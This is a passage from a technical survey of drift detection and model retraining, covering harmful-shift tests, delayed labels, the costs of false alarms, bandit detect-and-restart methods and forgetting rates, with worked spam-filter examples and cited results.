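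In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it batches of 50 images that were either clean or corrupted, for example by blurring the digits, drawing zigzags over them or shifting them. They counted a change as harmful if it raised the error rate by more than ten percentage points. Across 50 runs of each setting, only the shifted digits were consistently harmful, although a person would probably find them the easiest to read. A test for any change in the images could not have shown which corruptions were harmful.

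Podkopaev and Ramdas also examined conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence that the observations no longer come independently from one distribution. In the two-class example, they gradually raised the rarer class's share from 10% to 45%, which they count as benign, and from 50% to 85%, which is harmful. The martingales behaved much the same in both cases.

Harm in this sense is not the same as a need for retraining. The test would also report a rise in errors caused by noisier labels, which a new model cannot fix. When the rarer class's share falls, the old rule is no longer the best one, but the test raises no alarm because the error rate has fallen. Hinder and colleagues point out that a fixed model's error can change while the best model stays the same, and that the best model can change while the fixed model's error does not. The test therefore does not replace comparing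 the old model with a newly trained one.

### From a single test to a drift detector

If the distribution keeps changing, the test tracks the *running risk*, the average of the model's expected losses since deployment. Like DDM's overall error rate, this average reacts slowly after a long stable period. Suppose the filter's error rate rises from 20% to 30% after 10,000 stable predictions and the tolerance is five percentage points. The running risk does not pass 25% until after another 10,000 predictions, and the alarm comes even later.

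Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest Lorden's remedy of starting a new test at every observation, which guarantees an ARL of at least $1/\delta$ if each test has a false alarm probability of at most $\delta$. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses the same problem with another way of turning confidence sequences into a change detector. The detector's average delay is inversely proportional to the square of the rise in risk, so a change that raises risk twice as much takes about a quarter as long to detect.

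### Late and missing labels

The test for harm needs true labels, as do all detectors that watch errors. If every label arrives $L$ observations after the prediction, such a detector processes the same errors $L$ observations later, so its detection delay grows by $L$. In *What Changed?*, detecting a real drift took 1,300 observations with immediate labels, 2,300 with labels 1,000 observations late and 3,300 with labels 2,000 late. *DT-GOL* (2026) calls the interval between the drift and the first new labels a blind zone for adaptation. With a drift at observation 5,000 and labels 500 observations late, a learner has no labelled example of the new concept until observation 5,500. If the concept lasts for fewer than $L$ observations, it ends before any of its labels arrive.

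No threshold can shorten the wait for labels, so when labels arrive late, raising the threshold lengthens the total delay by a smaller proportion. With labels 1,000 predictions late, the whole-point CUSUM detects the filter's rise to 30% errors after 1,162 predictions with an alarm threshold of 39 points and after 1,242 with a threshold of 55. The higher threshold makes false alarms almost ten times rarer and lengthens the delay by 7%. With immediate labels, it would lengthen the delay by half.

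Some labels never arrive, and those that do may be unrepresentative. Prati and de Faria show that the measured error rate is merely out of date if neither the model's decision nor the label affects which labels arrive or when, but can otherwise be biased. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so a detector that monitors the lender's errors has no data on wrongful rejections. Similarly, if the lender predicts bankruptcy within a year, it may learn of a bankruptcy after a month but can confirm that there was none only after the full year. The newest labels are then all bankruptcies, which could look like a sudden change in the borrowers. The lender can avoid both problems by checking a random sample of cases, including rejected ones, and waiting the full year for each, but this takes time and money.

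### Watching the inputs

A detector that watches only the inputs avoids the wait for labels, but inputs can change without harm, and harm can occur without any change in the inputs. Suppose that the spam filter lets all newsletters through, that 4% of them are spam, and that it gets 24% of other mail wrong. Newsletters make up 20% of the mail, so the overall error rate is 20%. Now consider two possible changes:

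| Change | Newsletters' share of the mail | Share of newsletters that are spam | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users sign up for more newsletters | 20% to 50% | 4%, unchanged | 20% to 14% |
| Users tire of the same newsletters | 20%, unchanged | 4% to 54% | 20% to 30% |

The first change gives an input-based detector evidence of $D = 0.223$ per message, so by the first-order formula it would raise an alarm after about 41 messages at an ARL of 10,000, but retraining then would be pointless. The second change is harmful but leaves the input distribution the same, so $D$ is zero. The lower bound $\ln(g)/D$ is therefore infinite, and no method that uses only the inputs can detect the change with any amount of data.

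*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the same limit in general terms. Without labels, a detector can find only virtual drift or a mixture of virtual and real drift. Even in a mixture, the evidence comes from the change in the inputs.

Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari, in *A Robust Drift Detection Algorithm with High Accuracy*, try to ignore virtual drift without using new labels. They train a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions that mostly contain one class, and then test whether the spread of the data within each region has changed. The method assumes that real drift alters how observations fall into these regions, while virtual drift mostly does not. Their experiments created both kinds of drift by altering features of the inputs, so the results do not cover the second row of the table, where the regions would look exactly as before.

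### What labels cannot settle

Real drift can be hard to detect even when every label is available. In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues call a detector *universal* if, given enough data, it is more likely to raise an alarm when there is drift than when there is none, whatever the distributions. They report that universal detectors exist for changes in the inputs, and for changes in the inputs and labels taken together. In both cases, drift means that the data depend on time, and statisticians have good tests for dependence. Real drift means that the label depends on time even when the input is known, and earlier work had proved that no useful test for this kind of dependence works for all distributions. The same input may never occur twice, so a test has to assume something about how similar inputs behave.

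A constant error rate does not rule out real drift either. Suppose that the shop in the earlier example sends three equally common kinds of mail, and that customers at first regard only the first kind as spam and later only the second. A filter that judges by sender should let everything through both before and after the change, and it gets a third of the messages wrong each time. Hinder and colleagues prove that any class of yes-or-no models with limited flexibility has such cases. These changes matter to someone who monitors the shop's mail, but a learner that must keep the same kind of model loses nothing by missing them, because retraining would produce the same rule.

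They suggest using a detector for any kind of change to find when the data may have changed, then running a separate test for real drift at that point. For a learner with few labels, an alarm about the inputs is therefore a reason to obtain some new labels before deciding whether to retrain. But such alarms would never lead it to check for the case in the second row of the table, so it also needs some labels when there is no alarm.

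### Testing for harm with few labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, extend the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to streams with no new labels. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error from the input alone. They use old labelled data to choose a cutoff such that most observations with estimates above it have large errors. After deployment they track the share of observations above the cutoff, correct it for observations flagged wrongly, and raise an alarm when the lower bound on the corrected share is too high. The estimates can be quite inaccurate, as long as they mostly rank large errors above small ones.

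The limit on false alarms now depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged observations do not become more common than they were in the old data. In a test on US census data, Amoukou and colleagues applied models from one state to other states and years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. It could not detect the second change in the newsletter example, because the estimated errors depend only on the inputs and would stay the same.

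A few true labels remove the need for such an assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to produce synthetic labels for the unlabelled data, and then use the true labels to correct the result. In simplified form, their estimate of the current risk is

$$\hat{R} = \eta\,\tilde{R}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\hat{R}_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\tilde{R}_{\text{labelled}}\right),$$

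where $\hat{R}_{\text{labelled}}$ is the average loss according to the true labels, each $\tilde{R}$ is the average loss according to synthetic labels, and $\eta$ sets how much weight the synthetic labels get. On average the two $\tilde{R}$ terms cancel, however bad the synthetic labels are, so the estimate is right on average and the limit on false alarms still holds. Good synthetic labels make it less noisy, which brings the alarm forward.

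The gain in the experiments was modest. One experiment added growing noise to a classifier's images, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The running risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The original test raised its alarm at about step 800 and the new one at about step 760, while a monitor with no labels raised none in the period. Another experiment monitored a language model that began to receive harder questions. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the original test raised its alarm at about step 530 and the new one at about step 500. Better synthetic labels reduced the average alarm time from 509 steps with the weakest labelling model to 450 with the strongest.

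The method compensates for scarce labels but not for late ones, because its correction is valid only if the labelled and unlabelled observations at each step come from the same distribution. If all labels arrive 1,000 observations late, the true labels available just after a drift still describe the old concept and cannot correct synthetic labels for the new one.

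## What does a false alarm cost, and what does a missed drift cost?

Retraining a spam filter may take seconds on a laptop, while retraining a large image classifier can take days on specialised hardware, so one alarm threshold cannot suit both. To choose a threshold, the owner has to express the costs of a false alarm and a late alarm in the same unit. For a classifier, the most convenient unit is one wrong prediction. If a wrong prediction costs \$2 and a needless retraining costs \$1,000, a false alarm costs as much as 500 wrong predictions.

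### The parts of a false alarm's cost

The computation used in retraining is the easiest effect to measure. In *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025), training models to recognise animals in photographs took four H100 graphics processors two days. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) measured the energy used by models that predict disk failures at the storage company Backblaze and failed computing jobs at Google and Alibaba. Retraining on recent data alone took up to 25% less energy than retraining on all past data. Retraining only after a drift alarm took up to 40% less than retraining on a fixed schedule, but this saving depended heavily on the detector, which itself uses energy and triggers needless retraining if it is oversensitive.

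A new model may also need labels that nobody would otherwise have collected. For the failure predictors, engineers must trace each failure to its cause, which takes much of their time. People must then check the new model before it goes into use. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) lists validation, governance and disruption to users among the costs of retraining too early, and Regol and colleagues add the risk of deploying any new model. Not every alarm has to lead to a reset. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) sets separate costs for retraining, alerting a person and going back to an earlier model. If a person checks a false alarm and keeps the old model, only the time for the check is lost.

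A fresh model makes extra errors while it relearns. With the relearning period from the last section (22% errors over 4,000 predictions), a false alarm costs the spam filter 80 errors even when computing is free. (Some resets raise accuracy without any drift, as a later section explains.)

False alarms also make staff trust later alarms less. With an ARL of 10,000 and one drift every 20,000 predictions, a detector gives about two false alarms for each real drift. If staff who have checked several false alarms start to ignore all alarms, the learner keeps its old model even when the detector has found a real drift.

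### The parts of a late or missed drift's cost

After a drift, the old model makes excess errors until a new one replaces it. If the filter's error rate rises from 20% to 30% and a new model would bring it back to 20%, the excess error rate $e$ is 0.10, and every 100 predictions of delay add ten errors. The excess includes only errors that a new model would avoid, so a rise in label noise, for instance, leaves $e$ at zero.

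The wait for a new model includes the wait for labels, the detection delay, and the time to train and deploy the replacement. The alarm threshold affects only the detection delay. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated learners whose old model keeps predicting while the new one trains. In one setting, training and deployment took 520 observations. For the filter, that would add 52 errors per drift, however quickly the detector reacted.

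Missing a drift altogether causes far more errors. If the next drift comes 20,000 predictions later and nothing prompts retraining before then, the filter makes 2,000 excess errors.

### A simple rule for the ARL

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* credits Žliobaitė and colleagues (2015) with treating an update as an investment, which is worth making only if the return exceeds the cost. The delay bound from the theory of change detection makes it possible to apply this idea to the alarm threshold. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm in errors, $g$ the ARL and $r$ the number of drifts per observation. False alarms come about once every $g$ observations, so they cost $F/g$ errors per observation. Each drift costs $e$ errors for every observation of delay, and the delay is about $\ln(g)/D$. The total cost per observation is

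$$\frac{F}{g} + \frac{r\,e\,\ln g}{D}.$$

A longer ARL lowers the first term and raises the second. The derivative with respect to $g$ is $-F/g^2 + re/(Dg)$, which is zero at

$$g = \frac{F D}{r\,e}.$$

The rule is only an illustration, because it assumes that every drift has the same known size, every false alarm does the same amount of harm, and the detector achieves the first-order delay.

The table applies the rule to the spam filter, with one drift per 20,000 predictions.

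| Cost of a false alarm | Rise in error rate | Best ARL | Delay | Errors per drift from delay | Errors per drift from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 20% to 30% | 28,000 | 364 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 500 errors | 20% to 30% | 2.8 million | 527 | 53 | 3.6 |
| 500 errors | 20% to 22% | 610,000 | 10,900 | 218 | 16 |

If each false alarm causes a hundred times as many errors, the best ARL is a hundred times longer, but the delay grows by less than half. At the best ARL, false alarms cause $e/D$ errors per drift, whatever $F$ is, and the delay causes $\ln g$ times as many. A well-set detector for this filter therefore makes ten to fifteen times as many errors because of delay as because of false alarms.

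Mistakes in choosing $g$ are not equally harmful. With $F = 500$ and a rise to 30%, the best ARL gives a total of about 56 errors per drift. An ARL ten times too long raises this to 61, and one ten times too short raises it to 80. An ARL of 10,000 would give more than 1,000 errors per drift, nearly all from false alarms. An owner who is unsure of $F$ should therefore guess high.

The first-order approximation again overestimates CUSUM's delays, which would be about 200 predictions instead of 364, and about 360 instead of 527. This doesn't change the best ARL, which depends only on how fast the delay grows with the ARL.

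The last row of the table shows that the rule for $g$ is useful only for drifts that are worth detecting. The delay of 10,900 predictions is more than half the gap between drifts. Retraining would then save the filter two errors per 100 predictions over the remaining 9,100, or about 180 errors. If retraining after a real drift also adds 500 errors, the owner should not retrain for this drift. The random-walk approximation gives a shorter delay of about 4,600, but retraining would still save only about 310 errors.

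For a single decision, *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when the probability of drift exceeds the loss from a needless retraining divided by the loss from the errors that accumulate without one. If these losses are 500 and 2,000 errors, the probability must exceed 25%. Ten errors in a block of twenty predictions would then justify retraining if the prior odds of drift were 1 to 9, but not if they were 1 to 100.

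That calculation leaves out the owner's option to wait for another block of the stream. Waiting adds only two errors if the drift has begun, and it may prevent a mistake that causes 500. If the owner retrained when the probability of drift was just above 25%, almost three in four such retrainings would be needless. At the ARL of 2.8 million, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is false.

### Forecasting whether retraining will pay

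The rule for $g$ requires the size and frequency of drifts, which owners rarely know. Regol and colleagues instead forecast how accurate the old and new models will be. They divide time into $T$ periods with $n$ predictions each, and the learner may retrain once in each period. If a retraining costs $c$ and a wrong prediction costs $v$, the total cost is

$$vn\left(\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t + \sum_{t=1}^{T}p_{m(t),t}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{vn}.$$

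Here $\theta_t$ is 1 if the learner retrains in period $t$ and 0 otherwise, $m(t)$ is the period of the latest retraining, and $p_{i,t}$ is the error rate in period $t$ of the model from period $i$. The ratio $\alpha$ is the weight of one retraining relative to getting every prediction in a period wrong. With 2,000 predictions per period, $\alpha = 0.1$ means that one retraining counts as much as 200 errors. The objective has no separate terms for drifts or false alarms, so a retraining is a mistake if it adds more to the objective than it removes by reducing errors, whether or not the data have changed.

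Their method, *UPF* (uncertainty-performance forecaster), works as follows.

1. Train a model for each of several past periods and measure its error rate in later ones. In the experiments this gave 21 measurements.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts an error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and the latest shift in the average inputs.
3. Turn each prediction into a probability distribution, to allow for forecasting errors.
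4. In each new period, work out the distribution of the total future cost if the learner retrains now and if it keeps the old model.
5. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining.

Using the 95th percentile guards against bad outcomes. It gave lower costs than the median on five of six datasets, though not on the electricity data.

Regol and colleagues compared UPF with three detectors that trigger retraining, including ADWIN, each at significance levels of 5% and 50%. They also tested CARA, a method from Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2024) that weighs an old model's estimated loss of accuracy against the cost of retraining. For comparison, they included an oracle with access to all future error rates. The table gives results for the New South Wales electricity data over eight periods, with costs in units of one period's predictions.

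| Method | Retrainings at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Cost | Retrainings at $\alpha = 0.9$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| ADWIN, 50% level | 1.2 | 2.39 | 1.2 | 3.32 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Oracle | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN ignores cost, so it retrained equally often at both retraining costs, which was too rarely when the cost was low and too often when it was high. UPF adjusted in the right direction, but at the low cost it still retrained less than half as often as the oracle, and it closed only a third of the gap between the better ADWIN and the oracle. At $\alpha = 0.9$, UPF's lead over CARA is unreliable. Neither CARA nor the oracle retrained, so their costs should be equal, but the reported costs differ by 0.10, slightly more than UPF's lead.

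When Regol and colleagues combined the results for a range of values of $\alpha$, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA narrowly beat it on the flight-delay data. UPF's largest advantage was on the animal photographs, where its cost was 3.05, against 3.74 for the next best method and 2.50 for the oracle. On Yelp reviews, all the better methods were within 1% of one another. The detector baselines may be weaker than those in real use, because ADWIN monitored the distribution of the labels here instead of the model's errors.

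The paper also gives a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. Let $L$ be the most that moving from one period's model to the next can change the error rate in any period. The paper's lemma supports a limit of $T + 1 - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings in the best schedule, so no retraining is worthwhile if $\alpha > LT^2$. The printed limit, $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$, cannot be right, because with a single period it rules out retraining at any positive cost, even when retraining would save more than it costs.

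Regol and colleagues tested the effect of setting $\alpha$ wrong on one dataset. The costs of UPF and CARA rose by more than 1% only when the assumed value was far from the true one, and guessing too high did more harm than guessing too low. The rule for $g$ implies the opposite, probably because a learner with only eight chances to retrain may never do so if it overestimates the cost, while a CUSUM with too high a threshold still raises its alarm, somewhat later.

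### Spending a limited budget

If a learner can be retrained only a few times, a false alarm may use up a retraining that a real drift will need. Dasari allowed learners 5, 10 or 20 retrainings and compared a fixed schedule with two triggers, ADWIN and a limit on the recent error rate. On a set of card transactions of which 3.5% were fraudulent, ADWIN's false alarms used up every retraining before the drift in 51 of 54 trial settings.

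The test streams were artificial, with a drift halfway through, and the models learned only when retrained. After abrupt and gradual drifts, models retrained on a fixed schedule were 8.6 to 16 percentage points more accurate than models retrained by triggers. The triggers did better only when old concepts kept returning. The trigger based on an error-rate limit used most of its retraining budget before the drift, and ADWIN often missed gradual drift.

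This is weak evidence against triggers in general, because the error limit was too tight. The normal error rate was about 23.8%, and the trigger fired when the rate over the last 200 predictions passed 27%. A rate measured over 200 predictions has a standard deviation of three percentage points from chance alone, so the limit was only about one standard deviation above normal.

Slow deployment also left part of the retraining budget unused, because Dasari's learners could not start a retraining while another was under way. When training and deployment took 2,050 observations, they could retrain at most five times in a stream of 10,000, even with a budget of 20.

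The timing of retraining matters as well as its frequency. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested a cautious policy that learns when to retrain from the results of its earlier decisions. When labels arrived late, it did better than simple triggers and a fixed schedule that retrained equally often.

### When the learner must pay for its evidence

The spam filter receives a label whatever it predicts, but some other learners see only the result of the option they choose. For example, a website might show each visitor one of five advertisements to get as many clicks as possible. It learns nothing about how the other four would have done, so if an unpopular advertisement becomes the best one, the site may never detect the change. Researchers call this kind of problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after slot machines. They measure a learner's *regret*, the total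 reward it loses compared with always choosing the option that is best at the time.

Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, studied learners that detect changes and restart. The learner follows this procedure:

1. At regular intervals, try every option once, however poor it seems. This is *forced exploration*.
2. In all other rounds, follow an ordinary bandit algorithm designed for unchanging rewards.
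3. After each round, run a change detector on the past rewards of the option just tried.
4. If the detector raises an alarm, discard all past rewards and restart the algorithm.

Let $T$ be the number of rounds, $A$ the number of options, $N$ the number of changes and $C$ the most that one bad choice can cost. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

$$\underbrace{CTA(N+1)\delta_F}_{\text{false alarms}} + \underbrace{CTN\delta_D}_{\text{late detections}} + \underbrace{(N+1)R_B\!\left(\tfrac{T}{N+1}\right)}_{\text{ordinary learning}} + \underbrace{C\sum_{k=1}^{N} d_k}_{\text{detection delay}} + \underbrace{C\left[\bar{a}T + (N+1)A\right]}_{\text{forced exploration}}.$$

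Here $\delta_F$ is the chance of a false alarm, $\delta_D$ is the chance of a late detection, $R_B$ is the ordinary algorithm's regret when nothing changes, $d_k$ is the longest acceptable delay in detecting the $k$-th change, and $\bar{a}$ is the largest share of rounds spent on forced exploration.

The proof assumes that a single false alarm or late detection causes the maximum loss in every round. To make the expected loss from these failures negligible, the learner sets their probabilities, $\delta_F$ and $\delta_D$, below $1/T$. This is practical because the detector needs only about $\ln T$ observations of an option to reach probabilities that small.

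Collecting those observations is the expensive part. If forced exploration takes up a share $a$ of the rounds, each option gets one trial every $A/a$ rounds, so detecting a change takes about $(A/a)\ln T$ rounds. Over $N$ changes the delays cost about $N(A/a)\ln T$, while exploration costs about $aT$. The two costs are equal when

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{AN\ln T}{T}},$$

which makes each of them about $\sqrt{ANT\ln T}$. Ordinary learning costs about the same, so the total regret is of this order too. A learner that does not know $N$ can increase its exploration after each alarm and achieve the same rate. Huang and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee a regret of lower order than $\sqrt{ANT}$, so the method is within a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the best possible.

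The theorem requires each change to be abrupt and to shift the average reward of at least one option by some minimum amount. The changes must also be at least roughly $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ rounds apart, so that the detector can learn what is normal before the next one.

#### How much failures cost in practice

In simulations with five options and 100,000 rounds, Huang and colleagues found that detector failures did much less harm than the proof assumes. They allowed a false alarm probability of $1/\sqrt{T}$, about 0.3%, although the theorem requires less than one in 100,000. With changes about 10,200 rounds apart, klUCB, an ordinary algorithm, had a regret of 8,541 without a detector and 972 with one. When the detector missed a change, it typically missed about two in a row before catching the next, so the loss did not continue to the end.

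When changes came every 32 rounds on average, which breaks the separation condition, the detectors found at most 5.7% of them. Restarting still cut klUCB's regret by about a third. Detecting more changes did not guarantee lower regret. With the widely spaced changes, a learner using the UCB algorithm detected 8.5 of 9.6 changes and had a regret of 2,030, while the one using klUCB detected 7.7 and had a regret of 972. UCB tries inferior options more often, which helps to reveal changes but lowers the total reward.

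The average delay of about 25 rounds covers only the changes that the detectors found. The learners were probably already choosing most of the options whose changes were detected, since forced exploration at first tried each option only about once in 4,200 rounds. In a longer simulation of ten million rounds, the regret was 20,729 with forced exploration and 22,260 without it. This is weak evidence that forced exploration helps, because there were only 20 runs and their results varied by thousands.

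#### Harder bandit problems

Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, study options whose rewards depend on a state that keeps changing by itself, like a radio channel that is sometimes busy. These ordinary changes of state can look like drift and cause false alarms. To isolate the regret that detection adds, they compare the learner with an oracle that runs the same algorithm but restarts it exactly when drift occurs. The excess regret comes from exploration, delay, false alarms and misses. After each restart, their learner explores less and less often, so it does not require the number of drifts as an input.

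Their detector compares the average rewards in the two halves of a window, and its guarantee requires a very long window. With three options, 100,000 rounds, a shift of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and states that settle in a single step, their formula gives a window of about 131,000 observations of one option. Their simulations used the same numbers of options and rounds and the same size of shift, so this window would never have filled and the detector could not have raised an alarm. The low regret they report presumably comes from a shorter window, which the guarantee does not cover.

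*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends detect-and-restart to problems with very many options. For example, when the average reward is a linear function of an option's features, the learner needs to monitor only a few options whose features span all the others, because any change must affect at least one of them. An expanded version from October 2026, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, proves that if an ordinary algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, then with $N$ changes the restarting learner's regret grows like $\sqrt{NT}$, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as exploration does not dominate.

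| Result | Regret grows like | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | $\sqrt{ANT\ln T}$ | Abrupt, well-separated changes of a minimum size |
| Li and colleagues, 2026, rewards without states | $\sqrt{ANT\ln T}$ above the oracle's regret | Known minimum shift and long enough stable periods |
| Li and colleagues, 2026, rewards with states | $\sqrt{ANST\ln T}$ above the oracle's regret | As above, and states that settle within a known time $S$ |
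| DAL, 2026, linear rewards with $d$ features | $d\sqrt{NT}$, apart from logarithmic factors | Separated changes that are visible in the monitored options |

An earlier method called MASTER appeared to achieve similar rates without the separation condition. But its detector cannot raise an alarm in problems with fewer than about 143 billion rounds. The October paper also reports that an error in the analysis invalidates the published proof.

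Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that breaking the separation condition did little harm in their experiments because the learner cannot lose much during a stable period too short to detect. This argument depends on the detector picking up a later change, and it does not extend to gradual drift, for which DAL has no guarantee. In simulations where linear rewards drifted at random, DAL had less regret under slow drift than a method that steadily discounts old data, but more under fast drift.

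## Can a learner that adapts continuously avoid the choice?

A learner that steadily discounts old data, like the one that beat DAL under fast drift, has no alarm threshold to set and cannot raise a false alarm. Bayram and colleagues call this *blind* or *passive* adaptation, as opposed to *informed* or *active* adaptation, which a drift detector triggers. Someone still has to choose how fast a blind learner forgets. The faster it forgets, the more it follows noise and the less it lags behind change.

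### Learners without an alarm

A learner with a *sliding window* trains only on the latest $n$ observations. With *exponential forgetting*, every observation counts, but its weight shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. A learner with a *constant step size* moves its estimate a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new observation. For a simple average, this is the same as exponential forgetting and gives the weighted average that ECDD uses, with $\eta$ in place of $\lambda$. Models that learn by gradient descent, such as neural networks, use the same kind of update, with $\eta$ as the learning rate.

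Other learners keep several models and let them vote, with less weight for models that make more mistakes. After a long stable period, a model that suits the next concept may have almost no weight left. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, describe a remedy by Littlestone and Warmuth that keeps every weight above a minimum so that any model can recover.

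The height of the floor limits how much past mistakes count against a model. Suppose each mistake halves a model's weight, and no weight can fall below a thousandth of the highest. After a drift, the old spam filter gets 30% of its predictions wrong, and another model that suits the new concept gets 20% wrong. Starting from the floor, the better model must make about ten fewer mistakes than the old filter to catch up, which takes about 100 predictions on average. With a floor of one sixteenth, it must make only four fewer, which takes about 40 predictions, but a short run of unlucky mistakes can then more easily give the worse model the highest weight.

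### The best length of memory

Suppose that a learner estimates some quantity by averaging the last $n$ observations, each with random noise of standard deviation 1, and that the quantity moves by $d$ per step in a constant direction. Averaging reduces the noise to about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The oldest observation in the window is out of date by about $nd$, so the error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + nd.$$

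The derivative with respect to $n$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}n^{-3/2} + d$, which is zero at

$$n = \left(\frac{1}{2d}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The error at this window is $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, or about $1.9\,d^{1/3}$.

| Drift per step | Best window | Error at the best window | Error with a window of 100 | Error with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,357 | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.042 |
| 0.0001 | 292 | 0.088 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
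| 0.001 | 63 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 1.03 |

The best possible error grows with the cube root of the drift rate, so drift that is a thousand times slower reduces it only tenfold. The constants are rough because the average observation in the window is out of date by only half of $nd$. Using half of $nd$ would lengthen the best window in the middle row to 464 and lower the error to 0.070, but it would not change the powers of $d$.

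The same tradeoff between noise and lag holds for other kinds of memory. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) tracks a drifting class share by exponential forgetting with rate $\alpha$. The error has a noise term of $\sqrt{\alpha}\,\sigma$ and a lag of $\delta/\alpha$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\delta$ is the drift per step. Setting $\alpha = 1/n$ gives the formula for the window. According to *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026), the lowest error a sliding average can reach is of order $\sigma^{2/3}\nu^{1/3}$, where $\nu$ is the drift. Doubling the noise therefore raises the lowest error by 59%, and doubling the drift raises it by 26%.

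All this assumes that the drift keeps its direction. If each step goes up or down at random, the quantity moves only about $d\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ steps. For $d = 0.0001$ the best window is then about 10,000 observations, with an error of about 0.02. *OpenTwin* (2026) analyses this kind of drift for simulators of radio networks, and the best forgetting rate there is proportional to the ratio of drift to noise. An owner therefore needs to know whether the drift keeps its direction, as well as how fast it is.

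*Hybrid Feedback-Guided Optimal Learning for Wireless Interactive Panoramic Scene Delivery* (2026) reports the trade-off in an experiment with a learner that adapts to a changing radio channel. With a window of 50 time slots, its performance fell 4.5% short, compared with 8.1% for a learner that kept all its data. The loss fell and then rose as the window grew, and windows outside a limited range did worse than keeping all the data.

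### What the theory guarantees

Helmbold and Long proved some of the early bounds for learning under gradual drift. In their model the learner sees random inputs with correct labels, and at every moment some rule in a known class gets all the labels right. From one step to the next, that rule changes its answer on at most a fraction $d$ of inputs. Their learner keeps a window of recent examples and uses the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. It can hold its error rate to $\varepsilon$ if the drift is at most about

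$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{v\ln(1/\varepsilon)},$$

where $v$ is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. For two common classes, they also prove that no learner can tolerate drift faster than a constant times $\varepsilon^2/v$, even with unlimited computing power.

They explain this limit with a water truck that rolls slowly down a dusty road. Nobody knows whether the truck is spraying or empty, and every minute the learner must say whether a randomly chosen point on the road is wet. The first time a point lies behind the truck, the learner can only guess. With many trucks on many roads, the learner has to make many such guesses, even though every label it receives is correct.

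Noise makes the limit stricter. If no rule in the class is always right and the learner only tries to do nearly as well as the best one, the drift that Helmbold and Long's method tolerates falls to the order of $\varepsilon^3/v$, apart from the logarithm. The error from having only $n$ examples shrinks like $1/n$ with perfect labels, but like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with noisy ones. For $d = 0.0001$, balancing $1/n$ against $nd$ gives a window of 100 and an error of 0.02, compared with 292 and 0.088 in the noisy case. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for data whose rate of wrong labels varies from input to input, and its drift term again grows as $d^{1/3}$.

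Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, allow the speed of drift to vary and limit only its total. At each of $T$ steps a learner picks a point and pays a cost that depends on it. The cost function is convex, and the learner sees its slope only through noise. The *variation budget* $V$ caps the sum of all changes in the cost function, whether they come as a few jumps or many small steps. Their learner has no detector and simply restarts an ordinary algorithm every $B$ steps. Its regret is at most

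$$\left\lceil\frac{T}{B}\right\rceil G(B) + 2BV,$$

where $G(B)$ is the algorithm's regret over $B$ steps compared with the best fixed point. Since $G(B)$ is of order $\sqrt{B}$, long batches reduce the first term and raise the second. The best $B$ is of order $(T/V)^{2/3}$, which makes the regret of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Per step this is $(V/T)^{1/3}$, the cube root of the average drift.

Besbes and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a regret of lower order. If $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, the regret does too, so the average regret per step does not fall to zero. Even with a small fixed budget of $V = 1$, the regret over a million steps is of order 10,000, compared with 1,000 for unchanging costs. The bound covers the worst case, in which the cost function keeps switching between two nearly identical shapes that a learner can hardly tell apart. A detector would not help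 there. If changes are few, large and well separated, detect-and-restart learners can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, gives a bound for constant step sizes. When the learner starts at the right value and observes the target directly with noise, its total squared error over $T$ steps is at most

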